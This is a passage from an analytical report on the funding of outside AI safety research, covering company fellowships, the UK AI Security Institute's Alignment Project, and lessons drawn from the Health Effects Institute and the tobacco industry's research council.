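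### Anthropic's call for evaluations

In July 2024 Anthropic invited outside organisations to propose new evaluations of advanced models and offered to pay for their development. It gave priority to tests for its AI Safety Levels, the thresholds in its policy at which it commits to stronger protections. The dangers it listed included cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and models that act without human control. Anthropic also wanted better general measures of capability and safety, and tools that would help experts build tests without programming. It accepted proposals on a rolling basis.

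The subjects resemble those in the AI Safety Fund's calls four months later, but Anthropic was more like a customer, because it needed such tests to apply its own rules. A customer can reasonably specify what it wants in detail, and a test built to a developer's needs is more likely to affect a decision about a model. But a bad result could require Anthropic to delay a release or pay for stricter safeguards, so it had a financial interest in how hard the tests were to pass.

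Ownership matters more for a test than for a paper on alignment. A research group that owns its test can run it on every company's models and publish the scores, as SecureBio does with the Virology Capabilities Test. If the company that paid for the test owns it, the company can decide who uses it and whether anyone sees the results. Some secrecy is justified because models can learn the answers to published questions in training, but an independent group can keep the questions private just as well and still publish the scores.

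### Fellowships and recruitment

By 2026 both companies were offering fellowships, which pay a person for a fixed period, usually with a company mentor. Fellowships are harder to classify than grants, which normally support a project the researcher designed, or contracts, which buy a service. A fellowship can support independent research, but it also lets the company watch a possible employee at work for months.

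OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship in April 2026. The pilot runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing resources and mentoring from OpenAI staff. They can work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, a non-profit that supports AI safety research. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

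Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* lists the priority areas OpenAI chose. They range from ethics and privacy to the oversight of AI agents and severe misuse, and are broader than those of the Fast Grants. Selection was also slower, with almost 12 weeks between the deadline and the last date for decisions.

The Next Web noted that the announcement appeared on social media hours after a critical article in The New Yorker. The magazine reported that OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities on its tax filings. OpenAI could hardly have arranged a five-month programme with an outside host in a few hours, but it could have chosen when to publicise it. The claim about the filings is true of the short summary at the top of the 2024 return, which gives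 only the company's mission, but the return later describes grants for safety research and a new safety committee.

Anthropic's fellowship began in 2025 and works in a similar way. Fellows spend several months on a project that fits Anthropic's research priorities, with a mentor from the company, and aim to publish a paper. Anthropic has openly treated the programme as a possible route to a job and has hired former fellows. This benefits the fellows and may bring more researchers into the field, but it also gives those who hope to be hired a reason not to embarrass the company.

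Other Forum members run programmes that are even closer to employment. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that Google and Google DeepMind place students and fellows on their research teams for several months to work on subjects that include safety. Microsoft and Meta pay for outside work through academic partnerships, grants and residencies.

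### Credits and access to models

A company that gives alone could offer access to its unreleased models or to versions without safeguards, which the AI Safety Fund's calls did not. The fellowships have offered little such access. OpenAI gives its fellows credits for its API, the interface through which programmers use its models, but no access to internal systems. Anthropic's fellows also work mainly with public interfaces and open-weight models. Both companies give credits to outside researchers through separate schemes.

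Credits save grantees money, but they mostly buy the same access any customer can buy, so they do not solve the problem of refusals that SecureBio encountered with *ABC-Bench*. Interpretability, one of the main subjects of the Fast Grants, requires access to a model's internals, so a grantee without special access would have to study a model whose weights are public.

Outside groups have gained deeper access by testing models before release. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, prompted OpenAI to supply a version with stronger refusals. That is far more influence than a fellow with API credits is likely to have. But OpenAI can stop inviting a group at any time, without having to reject an application.

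### What a company chooses to support alone

A single company can also pay for research that a pooled fund leaves out. OpenAI's *Teen development research grants* invites proposals from any country on how AI affects teenagers and on safeguards to protect them. Psychologists, sociologists and public health researchers can all apply. The AI Safety Fund's calls did not cover such work, which concerns everyday use of a product rather than catastrophic misuse. Families have sued OpenAI over harm to teenagers, so the company has a clear reason to want better evidence and a clear stake in the findings.

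OpenAI's cybersecurity grants have been narrower in scope than the pooled fund's. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a page in a database of grant-makers, lists an OpenAI programme that excludes offensive security projects. In its cybersecurity call, Meridian asked for realistic tests of how well models can attack. The restriction keeps OpenAI from paying people to develop attacks, but a researcher who wants to measure a model's attack skills may have to find another funder.

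Pooling could protect such a researcher if one company changed its mind, since no single donor would control the whole budget. But the fund's applicants still faced delays when Meridian ran out of money, whereas OpenAI kept paying for alignment research after it had dissolved the team that chose the projects. A researcher's best protection is probably to have several funders that make decisions separately. OpenAI and Anthropic have helped finance another such funder, a British government fund to which OpenAI has contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

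## The Alignment Project: company money in a government-run fund

The Alignment Project funds AI alignment research by universities, non-profits and companies anywhere in the world. The UK government's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), launched it on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, three of the four companies that founded the AI Safety Fund, contribute, as does Amazon, but a government body writes the research agenda and runs the competition.

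### Who pays, and in what form

At the launch, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services joined public bodies from Britain and Canada, Schmidt Sciences, and two private backers, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and three other funders followed in February 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The additional funding came to £12 million.

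Published totals for the fund mix cash with computing credits, which researchers can spend only on a provider's services. The companies' contributions look like this:

| Company | Form of support | Published amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cash grant | £5.6 million ($7.5 million) |
| Amazon Web Services | Free cloud credits | No separate figure; the fund offered up to £5 million in credits |
| Anthropic | Computing resources | None |
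| Microsoft | Not specified | None |

OpenAI gave its own figure in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. Amazon's contribution is free credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025), and the technology news site DIGIT reported the £5 million limit. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports Anthropic's contribution of computing resources, and National Technology News' *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's AI alignment coalition* describes Microsoft's pledge as undisclosed.

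OpenAI's cash alone is about a fifth of the £27 million. If the total includes the full £5 million in credits, and all of them came from Amazon, the two companies' share is almost two-fifths, before counting anything from Anthropic or Microsoft. The institute has not published enough detail to confirm this. But OpenAI clearly put far more into this fund than the $1 million it is known to have given the AI Safety Fund, and more than the AI Safety Fund's entire second round.

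Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. The average is £450,000, or about $600,000, based on £27 million for 60 projects, though some of that may be credits. One of the larger grants will support five full-time researchers for two years at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany.

Commercial applicants can also receive venture capital. The investors take a stake in the company, so they have a financial interest in its success, unlike a donor who pays for a university study.

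### How the institute chose 60 projects

Applicants first submitted an eligibility statement and a short expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and timetable, and 200 on the budget. The deadline was 10 September 2025.

Research Sponsors, experts at the institute, then judged the eligible forms on five criteria. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists them as relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. Actionability means that somebody could use the results, and applicants had to consider how their work fitted the needs of industry or regulators.

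The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. It had planned to announce the shortlist on 17 September, a week after the deadline. If it kept to that plan and didn't start reviewing before the deadline, its staff had to judge more than 100 applications a day.

Each shortlisted team worked with a Research Sponsor for three to four weeks on a full proposal with a detailed budget. A separate panel then assessed the proposals and gave recommendations, and a selection board made the decisions, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The institute kept Research Sponsors off the panel because they might have favoured the teams they had helped.

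The 60 winning projects are fewer than 7.5% of the applications, a lower success rate than in the AI Safety Fund's second round (below 11%). The institute's staff rejected about seven in eight applications at the first stage, and 59% of the 101 shortlisted proposals then won a grant. The independent panel could reject weak proposals on the shortlist, but it could not bring back good ones that the staff had already turned down.

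The institute had aimed to tell applicants the outcome in November 2025. Ministers announced the grants on 20 February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That was just over five months after the application deadline, about half as long as applicants to the AI Safety Fund had waited. Some winners may have heard before the announcement.

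### What the projects study

The AI Safety Fund's calls focused on biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents. The Alignment Project covers more academic fields, including mathematics, learning theory (the mathematical study of how machines learn from data), economics and cognitive science. The institute wanted people from these fields who had never worked on alignment, so it grouped its research questions by discipline.

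One of the economics projects applies mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested people to a good result. A well-designed auction, for example, gives bidders a reason to reveal what an item is worth to them. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues want to design similar rules for AI systems. They are also studying "memory design", in which a developer decides what an AI system remembers, because that may affect how it behaves. This has no close human equivalent, since a company can't make an employee forget a conversation.

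Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but researchers struggle to predict which of many possible solutions a training run will reach. Silverstein and Ganguli will test an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers could better predict the outcome of training and perhaps steer it towards safer solutions.

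Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two other Stanford projects. Ben Van Roy is building a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system. John Duchi leads a study of the data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences.

Like the research behind OpenAI's Fast Grants, these projects are a long way from testing a product and pose little risk to any company.

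Projects last one year by default, and the first grants became public in February 2026, so most of the work should finish in 2027 or later. The institute does not seem to have announced any findings from the 60 projects.

### How much influence the companies have

The AI Security Institute wrote *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, which covers how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security and how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. The institute said in the agenda that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. Many of the alignment questions concern scalable oversight because the institute's researchers and their collaborators had worked on it, as the institute explains in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*.

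Companies have some indirect influence. In *Our priority research areas*, the AI Security Institute suggests that applicants look for ideas in lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit. The fund also has seven expert advisers, who the institute says "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund. They include Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who sits on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Kolter was already an adviser in July 2025, seven months before OpenAI's contribution, so the contribution did not get him the position, but he now advises a fund that OpenAI helps finance.

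Another conflict of interest involves an adviser rather than a company. Yoshua Bengio, one of the seven advisers, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants. LawZero is developing an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read. The institute said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of judging, and nothing suggests that Bengio took part in the decision. His work would be a strong candidate in any competition of this kind. Still, the institute should say how it handled the application, because Bengio helped guide the research focus of a fund that then gave his own organisation a grant.

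The institute's guidance lets each funder review applications and score them by its own criteria. A company could therefore influence which proposals received its money, even though it did not run the competition. Anthropic and Amazon joined before applications opened, so they could have done this from the start. There is no public record of whether they did.

OpenAI says its money did not influence the selection process and only let the fund pay for more of the approved projects. The timing supports this, because experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals when OpenAI announced its grant. A company that pays for the next projects on a finished list has much less influence than one that helps draw up the list. Limiting every corporate contributor to projects on a finished list would be a good rule, but the institute's published guidance does not require it.

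The rules on publication depend on who funds the grant. DSIT has published its standard agreement for grants from the government's own money. Under that agreement, researchers own what they produce and can use the grant to pay for publishing it. The department receives a licence to use the work, but the agreement does not require researchers to get approval before publishing.

Other funders can use different agreements. The institute told applicants that any limits on publication would depend on the funding source and the type of project, and advised them to clarify requirements with the funder before releasing results. A company could therefore ask for the right to review a paper, although no public document shows that one has. Renaissance Philanthropy, another of the fund's backers, helps administer OpenAI's grant, so the projects that OpenAI pays for may have a separate agreement. When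 the institute announced the 60 grants, it did not say which funder supported each project, so readers cannot tell whose terms apply to a given paper.

Grantees can receive cloud computing and credits for companies' APIs, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, but the fund does not promise them unreleased models or versions without safeguards. The institute advertises its own "priority access to top models" to job applicants, but does not offer to share it with grantees. Much of the theoretical work needs no such access. OpenAI considers it sensible for companies to do the research that depends on frontier models and large amounts of computing, while outsiders explore ideas that may not fit a company's plans. This arrangement also leaves the companies in control of who can examine their most advanced systems.

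### What changes when a government runs the fund

Unlike at the Frontier Model Forum, the companies have no seats on the board of the institute that runs this fund. The institute also has far more technical knowledge than Meridian had, with more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These staff should be able to recognise a weak proposal, though some may share their former colleagues' views of which problems matter.

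Outsiders can also find out more about the Alignment Project than about the AI Safety Fund. The institute published its criteria, timetable and answers to applicants' questions, and DSIT published its standard contract. The terms of the AI Safety Fund's contract are unknown. DSIT is subject to freedom of information law, so a journalist or a rejected applicant can ask for records, although the department may withhold some of them. A private trade body has no comparable duty to answer the public's questions. Britain's National Audit Office can also inspect how the Alignment Project's grantees spend the money.

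But a government operator can put pressure on researchers too. Under its standard agreement, DSIT can change a project's scope with reasonable written notice and end a grant with 30 working days' notice. It can refuse to let a grantee accept other funding for the same project. It can also stop paying, and demand its money back, if an employee of the grantee brings the department "into disrepute". These clauses are probably meant for fraud and scandal, and much of the wording looks like standard government language. A researcher whose findings contradicted government policy might still worry about the disrepute clause.

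The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on its progress. A large university can cover a month's salaries while it waits, but a new non-profit may struggle. The institute allows one advance payment in exceptional cases.

The state also has its own reasons for supporting alignment research. When ministers announced the grants, AI minister Kanishka Narayan called trust one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption. A government that wants people to use AI has good reason to make it safer, but also some reason to prefer research that reassures them. The government's concern with security also narrows the agenda. The institute accepted work on privacy only if applicants linked it to AI safety and security risks, and a psychologist studying chatbots and eating disorders would probably find little to apply for here either.

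The AI Security Institute needs good relations with AI companies because it depends on them for priority access to their models. It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. If a grantee found a serious flaw in one company's safety method, the institute would want to know, but it might also worry that publicity would make the company less willing to share its next model. This conflict would exist even if no company paid into the fund. There is no evidence that it affected any of the 60 grants, and it was unlikely to arise in the mostly theoretical projects that the institute has highlighted.

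Some people in the technology industry worry instead about overreliance on international technology companies. Capacity, a trade publication, reported such warnings and quoted Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud provider Civo. Civo competes with Amazon and Microsoft, so Boost has a commercial interest. But the concern has some basis, since researchers who build their experiments on one company's free credits may find it expensive to move them when the credits run out.

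Government backing has not made the programme permanent. In February 2026 ministers said that a second round would open that summer. By August the fund's website said, without giving a reason, that the AI Security Institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. According to the institute's *Grants*, its existing Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. That is much less than the Alignment Project's £1 million limit, so a team that had spent the spring preparing a large proposal for the second round would have had to shrink it or look for another funder.

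## Two older industry research funds: vehicle emissions and tobacco

The AI Safety Fund is too young to show how its managers would treat a grantee whose findings the companies disliked. Two American funds have much longer records. Vehicle makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have financed the Health Effects Institute (HEI) since 1980, and it has upheld research that the vehicle makers had reason to dislike. Cigarette companies ran a research council from 1954 until the late 1990s. The council paid for thousands of scientific papers while the companies continued to dispute that smoking causes cancer.

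### How the Health Effects Institute works

In 1977 Congress required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the EPA were on bad terms, and their competing studies settled little. In his talk *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, Greenbaum (2022), then president of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), called the result "dueling, defensive science". The head of the EPA and the car companies' chief executives decided they needed research both sides could trust, and HEI opened in 1980. By 1986 the EPA and 24 car and engine makers were financing 49 projects at an estimated cost of $15 million, according to *Air Quality Standards*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

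HEI's sponsors want different things. A regulator may welcome evidence that exhaust is harmful, because it supports stricter limits, while a car maker may hope for evidence that it is not. Each side has traditionally paid about half of the core budget, so neither could easily bias the research without the other noticing and threatening to leave.

The EPA and the main industry sponsors must both approve the members of HEI's board. This gives the companies some influence, but they cannot seat their own staff, because the directors are "not affiliated with sponsors", according to HEI Energy's *Our mission*, a page about HEI's research on oil and gas. The board appoints the members of two scientific committees without seeking the sponsors' approval.

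The Research Committee drafts the calls for proposals and chooses the studies after outside experts have judged the scientific quality of the proposals. The board gives final approval and checks that the selection was fair. The committee follows each study until the researchers hand in their final report. A separate Review Committee, which had no part in choosing the study, then examines the report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. HEI separates these roles because people who have picked a project and guided it for years may be reluctant to call it a failure.

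The Health Effects Institute (HEI) publishes every report together with the commentary, whether the findings are positive or negative, according to *HEI's Research and Review Processes*. Researchers may also publish in journals, but they must give HEI a full account of every analysis they performed. This rule makes it harder to report only the analyses with favorable results. HEI takes no policy positions because its board fears that readers would see later studies as attempts to defend them.

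According to the same page, sponsors have no part in selecting, overseeing or evaluating research. The detailed rules, in the Health Effects Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policies*, are a little looser. They bar sponsors' employees from sitting on either committee or judging applications, but let sponsors comment on a draft call for proposals. HEI may also take a sponsor's employee on a visit to a researcher's laboratory, or ask one to review a special report, if that person has the most suitable expertise. These exceptions seem reasonable in a technical field where companies employ many of the experts. But they allow sponsors to influence the research questions, and a researcher may occasionally have to explain unfinished work to an employee of a company that funds it.

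### The reanalysis of two air pollution studies

HEI's best-known test came in 1997, when the EPA set new limits on fine particles, specks less than 2.5 micrometres across that come from burning fuel. The agency relied partly on two studies linking these particles with early death.

The Harvard Six Cities Study had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After accounting for other risks, the researchers found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. The American Cancer Society study covered 552,138 adults in 154 cities and found a 17% difference for fine particles. Critics in industry and Congress questioned the methods and demanded the raw data. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality, so they could not simply publish the data.

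Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to arrange an independent reanalysis of their studies and offered full access to their data. According to HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000), the board first appointed nine experts to supervise the work and excluded anyone who had taken part in the original studies. It did not exclude people with known opinions. Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published criticisms of this kind of research, and the report cites those criticisms.

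The panel then held an open competition, which drew 13 teams. It checked the best candidates for three conflicts of interest: research meant to support one side of the dispute over the limits, close ties to the original researchers, and authorship of the EPA's own scientific review. A largely Canadian group led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa won. In March 1998 everyone involved signed an agreement on access to the data. The new team had to keep the data on a secure system and return or dispose of it afterwards. The original researchers could comment on the results in print but could not take part in the analysis.

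Krewski's team first audited a sample of the records and repeated the original calculations. Relative risk here is the death rate in the most polluted city divided by the rate in the least polluted, so 1.26 means a 26% higher death rate.

| Study | Original relative risk | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Six Cities | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| American Cancer Society | 1.17 | 1.18 |

The team then tested whether changes to the analysis would make the association disappear. Adding information that the original researchers had collected but not used, such as exercise and marital status, made no material difference. Other changes weakened the result. Pollution had fallen during the Six Cities Study, and allowing for this substantially reduced the association with fine particles, though it stayed statistically significant. In the cancer society's data, neighbouring cities tended to have similar pollution and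 similar death rates, so treating them as fully separate evidence had made the association look stronger than it was.

Sulphur dioxide, a gas that comes largely from burning coal, was also associated with mortality. Including it in the calculations reduced the association between particles and mortality. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible.

The reanalysis therefore upheld the finding that industry had attacked, after testing it more rigorously than the original researchers had. The evidence on sulphur dioxide was somewhat reassuring for the car makers that sponsored HEI, since power stations emit far more of it than cars do. Having two sponsors was also useful, because the critics would hardly have accepted a study funded by the EPA alone, and nobody else would have trusted one funded only by car makers.

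### HEI's weaknesses and its position in 2025 and 2026

HEI protects its choice and review of studies from sponsors' influence much better than its choice of questions. Every five years it writes a research plan that responds partly to its sponsors' needs, and the sponsors renew their funding on the same cycle. Companies that disliked a whole line of research could argue against it while HEI was drafting the plan, or give less at the next renewal, without interfering with any grant. This may do little harm while the EPA wants the subject studied, but it matters more for a question that neither the EPA nor the companies want to raise.

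HEI is also slow. Harvard wrote to it in April 1997, and the reanalysis came out in July 2000, three years after the EPA set the limits in dispute. Air pollution rules last long enough for such work to be useful in the next review.

The even split of funding has recently weakened. Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives these figures for the years to June:

| Source of revenue | 2024 | 2025 |
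|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the main air pollution programme | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |

Excluding the energy contracts, the EPA's share of the first two rows fell from 45% to 30%. Timing may explain part of the fall, because a new five-year grant was due to start in September 2025. But that grant is also smaller, at $15 million according to the federal award record on HigherGov, a database of government contracts and grants. The EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) put the award for 2015 to 2020 at $25 million. HEI spent $2.5 million more than it received in the year to June 2025, and its net assets have fallen from $10.6 million to $5.9 million in two years.

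The Health Effects Institute's *About HEI* once referred to "balanced funding from government and industry" but now calls the funding "joint".

The government's interests may be changing as well. The award record links the 2025 grant to three EPA goals: clean air, American "energy dominance", and protecting jobs in the car industry. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, January 2026) reported that the agency would stop calculating the economic value of better health when it sets pollution limits. HEI's research had supplied evidence for such calculations. The rules on committees and publication still protect individual studies, but balanced funding works only if the public sponsor has a reason to look for harm, and a regulator that shares the industry's priorities contributes money but does little to counter the industry's influence.

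### The tobacco industry's research council

In the early 1950s, studies linking smoking with lung cancer reached the public, and cigarette sales fell. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that John W. Hill, who ran a large public relations firm, persuaded the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies that they would do better to support science than to avoid it. In 1954 they founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research ten years later.

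The companies also took out a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to treat people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares technology companies with tobacco companies, draws on earlier histories to report that the tobacco companies afterwards privately accepted the evidence on cancer while planning to spread doubt about it.

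The tobacco committee got some of its expertise from an older industry fund, a research foundation that sugar companies had set up in 1943. It hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, as its associate scientific director. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, a study of internal sugar industry documents, suggests that he was well placed to pass on the foundation's methods.

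From the outside, the council resembled an ordinary research charity. Distinguished scientists sat on its advisory board, and it funded researchers at universities in the United States and abroad. In 1986 it said it had spent more than $130 million on independent research, which had produced nearly 2,600 scientific papers. That averages about $4 million a year since 1954. Abdalla and Abdalla put the council's lifetime spending at hundreds of millions of dollars and have no doubt that much of the work was good.

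The council existed to study tobacco and health, but most of its money went to research that had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. It favoured research on the basic biology of cancer and on other possible causes of the disease. One project examined whether keeping pet birds raised the risk of lung cancer. A biologist with a grant to study how cells divide could do excellent, honest work without producing findings that damaged cigarette makers.

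The industry's lawyers had a more direct role in what the council called "special projects". They chose these studies themselves, outside the scientific board's normal competition, and looked for academics whose work would help the companies argue that the evidence on smoking was inconclusive. These academics could also be useful as witnesses. According to a study of internal documents quoted by Abdalla and Abdalla, the people in charge of funding rejected any proposal that "acknowledged that nicotine is addictive or that smoking is dangerous".

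The ordinary grants also helped the industry in court. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that the council had supported. Such a list could help even if none of the funded scientists had said anything in the industry's favour. When the council announced its $130 million in 1986, 22 years after the US Surgeon General had reported on the dangers of smoking, it still maintained that eminent scientists considered the questions about smoking and health unresolved.

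### What the documents and the courts established

Outsiders could suspect the council's purpose from the subjects it chose, but they could not prove it until they saw the companies' documents. The first research based on such documents appeared in 1995, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, an article on lessons from tobacco. That year Lisa Bero and colleagues used documents from the cigarette maker Brown and Williamson to describe how the lawyers controlled outside research. Lawsuits in the late 1990s brought out many more documents.

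In 1998 the big tobacco companies settled with most American states. The settlement required them to dissolve the council and also closed the Center for Indoor Air Research, a second fund that had paid for studies of passive smoking and other indoor pollutants. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled in a racketeering case that the companies had deceived the public for decades. She barred them from recreating these bodies in form or function, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, a study of tobacco companies at scientific events.

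People outside the industry took about 40 years to establish why the council made the grants it did. Its published papers, respected advisers and long list of universities were all real, but they did not show its reasons.

### The two funds and the four decisions

| Decision | Health Effects Institute | Tobacco research council |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | The Research Committee, after consulting sponsors and others | The companies and their advisers, who steered money away from the harm done by smoking |
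| Who chooses recipients | Outside reviewers and the Research Committee, with final approval by the board | A scientific board for ordinary grants, and lawyers for special projects |
| Who grants access | HEI can see all the data behind its studies, and it negotiated access for the reanalysis | The companies kept their own knowledge of the dangers secret |
| Who controls publication | HEI publishes every final report with a critical commentary | Grantees published widely, and the companies publicised the work that suited them |

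The two funds differ most on the first decision, which is what to study. Distinguished reviewers are not enough if the funder has already excluded the awkward question. Good scientists advised both funds, and both sets of grantees published a great deal. But HEI paid for research on whether exhaust kills, while the tobacco council paid mainly for research on subjects other than the harm from smoking.

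A government operator is not a sufficient safeguard either. Around 1970 the National Cancer Institute, a US government agency, ran a programme to develop a less harmful cigarette and invited tobacco companies to help plan it. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that the institute did so because the companies had expertise it lacked and would have to put the results into practice. Both reasons were true, and both apply to AI companies today. The institute also assumed that the companies wanted safer products. HEI's founders did not have to trust anyone's motives, because they designed HEI for sponsors who already distrusted each other.

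### The argument of "The Grey Hoodie Project"

Abdalla and Abdalla named their paper after Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit sympathetic scientists. They argue that technology companies' grants to universities can serve the same four purposes as tobacco money: improving a company's image, influencing universities, shaping the questions scientists ask, and finding academics who will support the industry. They claim that the money distorts research even if nobody intends it to, because people who need grants learn what funders like. They don't accuse technology companies of doing this deliberately, since no court case has brought out the documents that could prove it.

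Their list of technology companies includes Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, three of the AI Safety Fund's four founders. The fourth, Anthropic, did not yet exist. They also cite a press report that Eric Schmidt, later one of the fund's donors, took advice on which AI ethics academics his private foundation should support.

For evidence, they looked up the funding of computer science professors at Stanford, Berkeley, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Toronto. In 149 of 267 cases, they could determine whether the professor had received money directly from a large technology company, and 52% of those professors had. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, the figure was 19 out of 33, or 58%. If former jobs and student funding also count, that figure rises to 32 out of 33.

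These figures show that industry money is common in the field, but they are weaker evidence that companies target their critics. The share for all AI professors in the same tables is also 58% (48 of 83), so companies may be supporting AI researchers in general, including those who study ethics. The percentages also leave out professors whose funding is unknown. When they are included, 39% of the ethics group are known to have received such money. Receiving a grant at some point in a career does not show that it changed a professor's research, which the survey did not try to measure.

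Abdalla and Abdalla report that early readers were defensive, and that many argued that peer review protects science from sponsors. They answer that medical journals had peer review throughout the tobacco industry's campaign. This is a good answer, because a reviewer can find errors in a paper about pet birds but cannot address the lack of funding for research on cigarettes.

Google has denied that policy influence drives its work with universities "in any way". A former employee in its policy department disputed this and described using a professor to influence policy. In 2017 Google itself questioned the research of a group that had criticised it, on the grounds that Oracle, a rival, was paying the group.

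Another objection is that the comparison persuades partly by association. Abdalla and Abdalla say they chose tobacco to provoke a "negative gut reaction", because readers would not otherwise take conflicts of interest seriously. That may be effective, but it can also make ordinary grants look sinister before anyone has examined their terms. They concede that the analogy is imperfect, that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that harm from an algorithm is harder to trace than a death from smoking.

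They would also rather avoid conflicts of interest than manage them. They think people who study a technology's effects on society should not take its makers' money at all, although such funding may be acceptable for technical problems. HEI is the best counterexample, because it has managed a serious conflict of interest for decades with rules that sponsors could not easily bend. But it had a regulator as a partner throughout, so its record doesn't show how well the same rules would work with industry money alone. The paper also suggests that companies might give to national funding bodies instead of individual researchers, an arrangement close to the British government's Alignment Project.

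### How far the comparisons fit AI companies

The tobacco comparison fits best where companies use research funding to show that they are responsible. Tobacco companies told jurors about their grants, and the Forum linked the AI Safety Fund to the companies' voluntary pledges at the White House. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* reports that, according to a 1989 planning document, tobacco companies knew their voluntary agreements with governments did not work and promoted them partly to avoid binding rules. Nothing comparable has come to light about the AI companies' pledges, but that is only mildly reassuring because the tobacco papers stayed hidden for decades.

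The comparison is much weaker on the tobacco industry's central deception, which was to deny a danger that cigarette makers privately accepted. AI companies have publicly warned that their products could help people make weapons, and the fund has paid for tests of that risk. The tobacco council's grants include no obvious equivalent to SecureBio's virology benchmark.

The tobacco council also had one obvious question to study, so a critic could read its list of grants and see what was missing. AI companies face questions about weapons, cyberattacks, mental health, jobs and much else. If a fund studied the first two honestly and left out the others, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was avoiding them or sensibly leaving them to other funders.

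Access is a greater problem in AI than it was in either older field. Scientists could study smokers or measure a city's air without a company's permission. Abdalla and Abdalla say critical research on technology companies is nearly impossible without access to systems that the companies guard as trade secrets. This is overstated for models that anyone can use or download, but correct for versions without safeguards and models still in development. Even with all of HEI's committees, an AI fund could still depend on the companies for access to the systems its grantees need to examine.

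HEI's model would be hard to copy for other reasons too. The AI Safety Fund has no government donor, and the companies appoint the directors of the body that runs it. A review on the scale of the air pollution reanalysis would also be out of date before it appeared. A shorter review seems feasible. A group of experts who had no part in choosing the grants could publish a few pages on the strengths and weaknesses of each finished project.

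## How the fund compares with its members' budgets and with other funders

The budgets of the companies that founded the AI Safety Fund are many thousands of times larger than the fund. Several other sources of money for outside safety research are also larger than the fund, by a factor of about three.

The fund's $12 million averages about $3.9 million a year over the 3.1 years it had existed by early December 2026. This is a high estimate of its members' annual contribution to grants, because the grants made so far total only $9.2 million, or about $3 million a year, and philanthropists provided part of the money.

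### Company budgets

Alphabet, the parent of Google, one of the four founding companies, spent $159.8 billion on property and equipment in the 12 months to September 2026. That is the sum of four quarterly figures in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). In the last of those quarters, Alphabet spent $12 million about every half hour. It plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in all of 2026 and more in 2027, according to S&P Global (2026).

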